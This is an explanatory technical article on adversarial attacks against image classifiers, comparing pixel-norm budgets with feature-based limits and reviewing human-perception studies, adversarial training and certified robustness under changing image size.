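# Adversarial Attacks Limited by a Network's Internal Features Instead of by Pixel Changes

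## What is a pixel limit, and what would a feature limit replace?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "washer". An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that the classifier misclassifies it while a person still sees the same thing. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" after finding such images for every network they studied. Newer designs are also vulnerable. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a vision transformer that classified small colour photographs with 97.28% accuracy. A one-step attack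 that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range reduced the accuracy to 22.58%.

An adversarial attack needs a limit on how much it may change an image, since otherwise it could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. The usual choice is a pixel limit, which caps the size of the change in pixel values. A feature limit would instead cap the change in values that a network computes from the image.

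### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The classifier's loss $L$ is a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

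$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change $\delta$ under the measure the attacker has chosen. The altered pixels must also stay within the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for ordinary images.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced it. They set no budget, but they still measured the perturbation's size by how much it changed the pixels.

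An untargeted attack, like the one in the formula, succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. With that knowledge, the attacker can compute gradients through the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on one model and uses it against another.

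### Two norms on four pixels

Take a strip of four grey pixels with the values (100, 150, 200, 50). The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Three perturbations show how the two differ:

| Perturbation | Altered strip | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −4, 4, −4) | (104, 146, 204, 46) | 4 | 8 |
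| (4, 4, 4, 4) | (104, 154, 204, 54) | 4 | 8 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | (108, 150, 200, 50) | 8 | 8 |

An L2 cap of 8 admits all three. An L-infinity cap of 4 admits the first two and rules out the third, even though the third touches only one pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe L-infinity as a budget that applies to each pixel separately, with no limit on how many pixels change. Neither norm can tell the first row, a zigzag, from the second, a slight brightening of the whole strip. (Colour images have three values per pixel, and both norms usually treat each one as a separate entry. Budgets appear either on the 0–255 scale or as fractions, so 8 and 8/255 are the same cap.)

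*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies a cap on pixel changes by how images are stored. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than one step, or 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a smaller change. This argument is sound for changes below one step, but it does not justify a limit of 8 or 16 steps. At those sizes, the norm is a stand-in for what people notice, and researchers who use it have acknowledged that it is imperfect. Carlini and Wagner wrote, "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity," and left the search for a better one to later work.

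Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a budget above half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any picture into uniform grey, which defeats every classifier. The attack success rate therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it. This rate is the share of altered images that the target model gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Researchers often report a similarity score as well, commonly SSIM, which compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical.

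### One step of BIM, and how PGD differs

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes, the total rise in loss is roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change to its pixel. An L-infinity cap applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel doesn't limit how much another can change. The best choice is therefore to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of the gradient. L-infinity perturbations tend to cover the whole picture because a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

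The basic iterative method, or BIM, takes many small steps instead of one large one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)) \,\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. On the four-pixel strip, with a budget of 4 and a step of 1, one round goes like this:

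1. Compute the gradient. Suppose it is (0.5, −2.0, 0.1, −0.3).
2. Keep only the signs: (+1, −1, +1, −1).
3. Step: the strip becomes (101, 149, 201, 49).
4. Clip: pull any value that has strayed more than 4 from its original back to the edge of the cap, and keep everything between 0 and 255. In the first round there is nothing to pull back.

If the signs stay the same, four rounds produce the zigzag in the table's first row. A fifth round would give (105, 145, 205, 45), which clipping would change back to (104, 146, 204, 46). Kurakin and colleagues set the number of rounds by a rule of thumb, the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which is five for this $\varepsilon$.

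In a real network the signs do change, because BIM recomputes the gradient at each new position, and this gives it an advantage over the single jump. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested both approaches on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They found that the one-step method ruined the image at large budgets, while the iterative methods found finer perturbations that fooled the classifier more often.

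Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the same step but begins at a random point inside the cap. It is called "projected" because it returns to the nearest allowed image after each step. For L-infinity this is the clip; for L2 it means shrinking the perturbation until its length equals the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points to check whether it was getting stuck. They ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

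PGD's random start makes its changes easier to see. Although PGD had a slightly higher success rate than BIM, Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020) found its changes markedly more visible, so in *D2B* they compared their own attack with BIM. Their attack limits each neuron by quantiles of its activation distribution.

### Adversarial training

The main defence puts the attack inside the training loop. At each training step the procedure searches for a damaging perturbation of each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed version. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum,

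$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. A model trained this way is a hardened model. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler version on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017, the hardened model of Mądry and colleagues for small colour photographs scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8. Ordinary training of the same wide network gave 95.2% on clean images. That price persists: NIST still listed adversarial training among the most promising defences in 2025, and still named reduced accuracy as a drawback. The set $S$ matters just as much. Low loss over $S$ protects against perturbations inside $S$ and promises nothing about those outside it, so if $S$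 is a pixel limit, a change that breaks the pixel limit but looks natural falls outside the guarantee. Mądry and colleagues named richer notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research.

### What the network computes in between

A network computes a series of intermediate values, called features or activations, between the pixels and the final probabilities. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across its input. For example, a minimal filter with two weights, (−1, +1), subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it turns the strip (100, 150, 200, 50) into (50, 50, −150). Most such networks then apply a rectifier, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves (50, 50, 0). The result is positive only where the picture gets brighter from left to right, so the filter is a crude edge detector.

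The zigzag changes the features to (42, 58, 0), while the uniform brightening leaves them unchanged at (50, 50, 0), even though the two perturbations are the same size under the pixel norms. The zigzag also moves the third value from −150 to −158 before the ReLU, but the ReLU outputs 0 for both, so later layers receive no trace of that change.

Real layers have many filters, and each later layer works on the output of the one before. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network whose first layer had 96 filters, each seven pixels by seven. The paper traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects.

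Later work finds a similar order in newer designs, including vision transformers, whose layers can draw on the whole image from the start. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled individual neurons in four vision transformers with the word that best matched the images each responded to. Colours dominated the first layer but had almost vanished by the last, where objects, animals and plants were dominant. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, examined which images lie close together in each layer. In the early layers of all four models they tested, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a basic property with it, such as colour warmth or edge density, against about 15% by chance. This share dropped in the late layers of the two models trained as classifiers but stayed high in the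 two trained without class labels, so late layers do not always discard colour and texture.

The label "dog-face detector" is also too simple, because a single neuron can respond to several kinds of object. *Feature Visualization* (2017) documents one that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies, so holding its activation constant does not hold any one visible property constant.

### Features as target, features as limit

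An attack can use features in two ways. The first is as a feature target, meaning that the attack tries to disturb the features themselves. With $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$ at some layer, the attack might push $\phi(x+\delta)$ as far as possible from $\phi(x)$, or pull it towards the features of a different picture. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes the second variant under the name "feature adversaries". This attack minimises the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the other picture, while an L-infinity cap still limits the pixel changes. A feature target replaces the loss but leaves the pixel limit unchanged.

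In the second use the loss stays and the cap moves:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, \phi(x)\big) \le \tau$$

This is a feature limit, with $\tau$ as its budget. Only this use replaces the pixel limit. The distance $d$ can be a separate allowance for each neuron, as in D2B, or a single number such as LPIPS, a learned distance between images computed from a network's features. The network that supplies $\phi$ is called the reference model, and the network under attack is called the target model. They may be the same network. The simple clip no longer works because the attack changes pixels, while the limit applies to values computed several layers later.

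A "feature indicator" is any quantity computed from intermediate features that an attacker uses to measure how much an image has changed or to decide in which direction to change it. The phrase is descriptive and is not the established name of a method. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, groups attacks that manipulate internal representations under "latent-space attacks".

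In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out a problem with feature distances. Computer-vision researchers were already using distance between network features to approximate perceived distance, yet adversarial examples are pairs of images that look identical but end up far apart inside the network. Under a feature limit, an error in that direction mostly makes attacks less likely to succeed, because the limit rules out changes that nobody would have seen. A limit that froze the target model's last hidden layer would make it impossible to change the label, so the cap has to leave some slack, sit at an earlier layer or use a separate reference model. The opposite error, in which images look different but have similar features, is worse for appearance because it allows visible changes. If the two-weight edge filter were the only feature under the cap, an attack could brighten the whole strip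 by 55 levels, until its lightest pixel reached 255, and the measured change would be zero.

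## Why does a pixel limit say so little about what people see?

A pixel limit goes wrong in both directions: it forbids changes that nobody notices and permits changes that people see at once.

Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is practically invisible, but each pixel takes its neighbour's old value, so at a sharp edge the change is as large as the difference across the edge. For example, shifting the strip (100, 150, 200, 50) one place to the right and repeating the first value to fill the gap gives (100, 100, 150, 200). The last pixel changes by 150, nearly nineteen times a cap of 8.

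Conversely, a small pixel change can be easy to see. The pixels in a patch of clear sky have almost the same value, so raising some by 8 and lowering others by 8, which a cap of 8 permits, can cover it in visible grain. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to hide objects from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The changes stood out in uniform regions and were harder to spot in heavily textured ones.

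### What the norm leaves out

The usual pixel norms belong to one family, the p-norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, and setting it to 2 gives the L2 norm. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the L-infinity norm.

Shuffling the entries of $\delta$ across the picture, or flipping some of their signs, doesn't change the norm, so the zigzag and the uniform brightening of the strip have the same norm. But the eye compares each point with its surroundings, so the arrangement of the changes strongly affects what a viewer sees.

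The formula also leaves out the original image $x$. A change of 8 counts the same on gravel as on sky, although neighboring gravel pixels already differ by far more than 8, which hides the added noise. Vision researchers call this effect masking. *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates it by adding equal amounts of noise to two copies of one image. Both copies had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 19.46 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the mean squared change, so the two perturbations had the same L2 norm, and the typical change was about 27 levels per pixel value. Randomly scattered noise produced heavy grain, but noise that followed the image's texture was hard to see, even at more than three times a cap of 8. Quan and colleagues judged this single image by eye, so the example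 demonstrates the effect but doesn't measure its strength.

### What people notice

In 2018, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter compared pixel norms with human judgements in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They used thumbnails from two standard collections, handwritten digits and colour photographs. People could put two altered versions of a thumbnail in different categories even when both were the same distance from the original. This happened with the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the 0-norm, which counts how many values have changed.

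Asking people to categorise thumbnails is a coarse test, because they notice a change in a normal-sized photograph long before they would call its subject something else. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) therefore measured the point at which people first notice a change. They also surveyed 32 papers to find out why researchers used pixel norms. Of these, 27 used the norms in attacks, and each of the 27 had more than 100 citations. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

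Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each altered in ten ways. They used arrow keys to strengthen or weaken each change in steps, and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. Eight of the ten changes moved a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering light ones. The other two followed the directions of real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, on a classifier called Inception V3.

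The equal-sized changes test every p-norm at once. If $s$ values each move by $a$, the p-norm of the change is $a\,s^{1/p}$, so two changes that touch the same number of values have the same p-norm when $a$ is the same, whatever $p$ is. If some p-norm predicted what people notice, both changes would become noticeable at the same $a$. On the cat, 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at a median change of 62 levels. The median was only 37 when the 288 values lay around the cat's eyes, so no choice of $p$ can explain the results.

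The results for the panda show how badly particular norms fit. The last two columns of this table follow from the medians and the formula above:

| Change to the panda | Values changed | Change per value when noticed (L-infinity) | L2 | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
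| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |

Values vary more than ninefold within both the L-infinity and L2 columns, whereas all four values in a column would be equal if that norm matched perception. An L-infinity cap loose enough to allow the barely visible red dots would also allow the square at nearly ten times the strength at which people noticed it. People also noticed the square sooner than a change to the whole picture, which has almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

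The mismatch is even larger when only one value changes. Many participants never noticed when a single red value changed by 128 levels, the largest change tested. A limit of 8 levels rules out that change but allows the 6-level change to the square that the median participant noticed.

Of all the measures Sen and colleagues tested, the pixel 3-norm varied least across the images that people found just noticeably different. In the table, it reduces the spread to a little over threefold. This is an easy improvement, but the spread is still far too large for a reliable threshold of visibility.

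SSIM failed the same kind of test, and so did a distance between network features. Sen and colleagues measured the feature distance in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, which gives 2,048 numbers per image. For the macaw image, the median feature distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD direction. Feature distances fitted the human data so poorly that Sen and colleagues left them off their main chart.

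This second failure also counts against feature limits, because it shows that replacing pixels with activations does not in itself bring a measure closer to what people see. The test was hard on features, though, because the PGD direction came from an attack on Inception V3, the same network used to measure the distance. Adversarial examples lie far from their originals by such a measure, as Goodfellow and colleagues had warned. Sen and colleagues also tested only one late layer, and they did not test LPIPS, which weights features to fit human judgments. Their finding is clearer evidence against a careless choice of features than against feature limits in general.

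The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original whenever they liked. Changes are harder to notice without the original, so the thresholds probably overstate what an ordinary viewer would detect.

### One cap, many scores

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often report LPIPS and SSIM alongside the pixel limit. A lower LPIPS means two images are more alike. These scores show how much image similarity can vary under the same limit, but they don't replace human judgments.

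*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) compared tools that alter street photographs to stop AI models from working out where they were taken. Two of the tools, GeoShield and MM-PGD, are adversarial attacks with the same L-infinity cap of 8/255. Over 100 photographs, GeoShield had an LPIPS of 0.273 and MM-PGD had 0.035, which the paper reports as a 7.7-fold difference. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the share of pixels each tool changed, which was 99.3% for GeoShield and 61.3% for MM-PGD.

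The difference in coverage alone looks too small to explain the gap. The same comparison gives a PSNR of 34.16 decibels for GeoShield and 45.51 for MM-PGD, which corresponds to typical changes of about 5 and 1.4 levels per value. GeoShield used much of its allowance almost everywhere, while most of MM-PGD's changes were far smaller than its largest one. The L-infinity norm records only the largest change, and by that measure MM-PGD was slightly worse, with a measured peak of 0.035 of the pixel range against GeoShield's 0.031.

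The same cap also produces different scores on different images. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives averages over its whole set:

| L-infinity budget | LPIPS (mean ± standard deviation) | SSIM (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

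Average distortion rises with the pixel limit, so the limit gives some information about distortion. But at a limit of 8/255, the spread in LPIPS between images is nearly as large as the average.

A harmless edit can score about the same as an attack. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four vision-language models with a cap of 8/255 and scored two ordinary edits for comparison:

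| Edit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Crop by two pixels, then resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| High-quality JPEG copy | 0.006 | 0.967 |

The crop moves edges slightly, which can easily push pixel changes past an L-infinity limit of 8. Its LPIPS score is close to the attack's, but its SSIM score is much worse, which suggests that SSIM, like the pixel norms, is somewhat sensitive to small shifts. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found the attack perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images.

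The two scores can also conflict when applied to attacks. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two variants of an attack at the same budget. The variants had LPIPS values of about 0.24 and 0.38, yet SSIM stayed near 0.96 for both. In the same experiments, JPEG compression scored well on LPIPS despite leaving significant artefacts. A good score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that people would not notice the change.

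An L1 budget limits the total change to an image, but an attack can concentrate that change in a few values or spread it across many. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the total budget and added a cap on the change to each value, which forced the attack to spread out. The total budget for ImageNet photographs was 20 times the full range of a pixel value. For one attack, APGD-L1, a cap of 4/255 per value cut the median LPIPS from 0.0155 to 0.0049, while attack success fell only from 89.4% to 85.5%.

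Some of that drop might have come from capped attacks using less of their budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack with its budget set to the total that each capped attack had used. The median peak was still 0.457 of the pixel range without the cap and 0.016 with it, so the capped attack had distributed its changes differently. They did not repeat the LPIPS comparison with matched totals. Two other L1 attacks showed smaller LPIPS reductions, of about 26% and 38%. Shirian and colleagues claim only that the measured distance is lower, not that people would see less.

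This result seems to conflict with the VeilLens comparison, in which the attack that changed more pixels scored worse, because the two norms limit different things. Changing more pixels adds to the total change under an L-infinity cap, whereas under an L1 budget it leaves less change for each pixel. Neither norm controls both the total change and the largest change to any pixel, and neither controls where the changes fall.

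A looser cap doesn't always make an image look worse. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran their attack on the model BLIP2-T5 with no cap and got an SSIM of 0.893 and an LPIPS of 0.097. A cap of 0.2 (51/255) made both scores worse, at 0.804 and 0.175. A much tighter cap of 20/255 improved them to 0.938 and 0.039, but the model still detected the hidden object in 30.8% of images, compared with 6.1% with no cap. They attribute the worse scores at 0.2 to texture. In their view, different regions need different caps, and a single high cap encourages visible changes in flat areas.

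### Repairs that stay in pixel space

If one number for the whole image is the problem, an attack can use a separate weight or cap for each region. Quan and colleagues sorted pixels into smooth areas, edges and textures. A filter measures how strongly the image varies in any direction around each pixel. Pixels with a weak response count as smooth. The rest count as texture where strong responses crowd together and as edges where they are sparse. The attack then minimises a weighted version of the squared L2 norm,

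$$\|M \odot (x' - x)\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $M$ holds one weight per pixel and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose the weight is 4 in smooth areas and 1 in texture. Moving a smooth pixel by 2 then costs as much as moving a textured pixel by 8, since both contribute 64 to the sum.

In 2021, Quan and colleagues tested this on attacks that use only the classifier's top label and work by trial and error. These attacks leave a lot of noise, so its placement matters more. After 12,000 queries to a ResNet-50 classifier, one attack reached an SSIM of 0.80 with the weights and 0.55 with the plain L2 norm, even though the weighted version contained more total noise (a PSNR of 25.07 decibels against 26.99). This fits the masking argument, but SSIM failed to match people's judgments in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

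*A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets local budgets by how much each region matters to the classifier. The method blanks out one square patch at a time and measures how much the classifier's outputs change. Patches that matter get a larger cap than the background. The method also replaces the sign of the gradient with a smooth function, so a pixel with little effect on the loss changes less than one with a strong effect. On small colour photographs, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with an SSIM of 0.947.

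Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, keep the caps unchanged but change where the attack tends to place the perturbation. Each location has its own randomly drawn cap, and the whole image has an L1 budget. They add a reward for perturbing places where the classifier's score for the correct class is most sensitive. Across ten hardened models, this raised attack success by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best matched attack. The share of the perturbation in the most sensitive tenth of the image rose from about 11% to between 19% and 30%.

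However, a region's importance to a classifier is a poor guide to how visible changes there will be. A dog's face may be the most useful evidence for the label "dog", and it is also where a person is likely to look. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, people noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than the same number of scattered changes. A budget that allows more change in important regions can reduce the total change an attack needs, yet put that change where people are most likely to notice it.

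An attack can also shape its noise by frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform brightness to the finest alternation between neighbouring pixels. In the strip (100, 150, 200, 50), the uniform pattern has strength 250 and the finest alternation has strength 50. The zigzag perturbation (4, −4, 4, −4) consists entirely of the finest alternation and the brightening (4, 4, 4, 4) entirely of the uniform pattern, each with strength 8. A cap of 10% of the image's strength at each frequency would allow 5 for the alternation and 25 for the uniform pattern, so it would rule out the zigzag and allow the brightening. A perfectly flat strip has no alternation, so the cap would allow no zigzag there.

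A frequency cap makes the allowed change depend on the image, which a plain norm cannot do. But a transform of the whole picture mixes its regions together, so grass at the bottom of a photograph would let the attack add fine noise to the sky. The cap therefore needs to work on small windows to follow local texture.

### Why researchers keep pixel limits

All these repairs lose some of the advantages of a plain pixel limit. Shirian and colleagues note that a shared norm makes results reproducible and comparable across attacks and models. Anyone with the original and altered images can recompute the norm with a few lines of code. A texture-weighted norm depends on the texture detector and its thresholds, and a feature distance depends on the reference model, the layer and how the image was scaled before entering the network.

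A pixel limit also takes little computation to enforce, since clipping is much faster than computing a gradient. Two attacks under the same limit search the same set of images, so any difference in success comes from how well they search. That comparison is fair even if the limit is a poor measure of how visible the changes are.

Pixel limits also make it possible to prove that no attack within the cap can succeed. Suppose every value in the strip may move by up to 4. The edge filter (−1, +1) subtracts neighbours, so each of its outputs can move by at most 8. The first two outputs, originally 50, must stay between 42 and 58. The third, originally −150, must stay between −158 and −142, so the ReLU always turns it into 0. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives a range for each final class score. If the bottom of the correct class's range is above the top of every other class's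 range, no perturbation within the cap can change the label.

The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation treats values that depend on the same pixels as if they could move independently. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists. A feature limit makes the proof harder from the start, because the boundary of the set of images it permits depends on all the reference model's weights up to the chosen layer, instead of being a simple box around the original. A proof would have to account for that boundary and for the target model's response to every image inside it.

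## In what sense does a pixel limit scale poorly?

Saying that pixel limits scale poorly can mean four things. A fixed limit might have a different effect on larger images. It might be too small to fool a hardened model unless the attacker raises it until people can see the changes. Each data set or model might need its own limit. Or the attack might take too much computing time. The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others, and attacks with pixel limits take less computing time than attacks with feature limits.

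### Larger images

Let $d$ be the number of values in an image, three for each colour pixel. Under an L-infinity cap of $\varepsilon$, no squared change can exceed $\varepsilon^2$, so

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A perturbation reaches this maximum when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, which is close to what the fast gradient sign method does. For a cap of 8/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the maximum grows like this:

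| Image size | Values | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | 55.6 |

The perturbation does not become more than four times as visible when its L2 norm rises from 12 to 56, because each value still moves by at most 8 levels and the image's L2 norm grows at the same rate. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, 2018) therefore multiplied the L-infinity budget by $d^{1/p}$ to get the corresponding p-norm budget, which keeps the average ratio of image to perturbation constant. They suggested that this scaling might also match a constant threshold of human perception, but they did not test it on people.

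Viewing conditions also affect how visible the noise is. If both pictures fill the same width of a screen, the larger one has smaller pixels, so its fine noise blends together more. If both appear at one screen pixel per image pixel, the noise looks the same in any small patch but covers a larger area in the larger picture.

Under the square-root rule, an L2 budget must be adjusted for image size. A cap of 12.2 allows 8 levels per value at 224 × 224, but only 1.75 when the change is spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 image. Measurements of what people can see have the same problem. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, found in pilot data that an L2 change of 5 was below people's threshold for detecting noise. On a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, that is about 3.3 levels per value. The full allowance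 of 12.2 is more than twice as large, but their result does not establish exactly where detection begins.

### Input size and vulnerability

A larger image also gives the attacker more values to change. For small changes, a step along the signs of the gradient raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that this increase would grow in proportion to $d$, the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the prediction to $\sqrt{d}$, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights.

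A neuron connected directly to $d$ pixels typically starts with weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which keeps its output at a steady scale. With four inputs, each weight is about 1/2, and moving every input by 4 in the harmful direction changes the output by 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8. With sixteen inputs, each weight is about 1/4, and the change is 16 × 4 × 1/4 = 16. Using four times as many pixels doubles the change in output. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical effect is 4 in both cases.

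Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root growth holds at the start of training for networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged 32 × 32 photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and the larger inputs were easier to attack, although accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. Training on PGD examples weakened the effect and eventually removed it. The test attacks changed pixels by only 0.08% of their range, about a fifth of one level, so the experiment is more direct evidence for the small-change theory than for what happens at 8 levels.

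Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for the cause in the data instead. They treated each image as a point in a cube with one axis per value. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that class $c$ reaches anywhere in the cube, which equals 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube. Take any classifier that assigns at most half the cube to that class. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example lies within distance $\varepsilon$, is at least

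$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The formula holds for both the L2 and L-infinity norms. With $U_c = 1$ and an L2 budget of 1, it gives a bound of 99.97% at any image size. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, that budget is only two-thirds of a level per value. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing. Real photographs are also far from evenly spread because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which makes $U_c$ much larger and weakens the bound.

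Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels, $b$ on each side, enlarges the image without changing its content. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same, provided the L2 budget grows by a factor of $b$. An L-infinity budget can stay fixed because a classifier for the enlarged digits can average each block back to one pixel, and averaging changes of at most 8 levels never produces a change above 8. In their experiments, ordinary classifiers were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. For hardened classifiers, the L2 change needed to fool them doubled each time the side length doubled, consistent with the theorem.

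The two groups blame different causes, but both found that extra pixels need not make a classifier easier to fool. Extra pixels can even help: when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used real 256 × 256 photographs, PGD training balanced accuracy and robustness better at full size than on shrunken copies.

### Guarantees that shrink with size

The range calculations that can prove a classifier safe under a pixel cap are hard to extend to large networks and images. Randomised smoothing is a more scalable alternative. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise on each value has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most common labels appear with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. With normally distributed noise, no perturbation smaller than the following radius can change the answer:

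$$r_p = \frac{\sigma}{2\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right), \qquad p \ge 2$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33. The radius does not depend on $d$ for the L2 norm, but it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for L-infinity.

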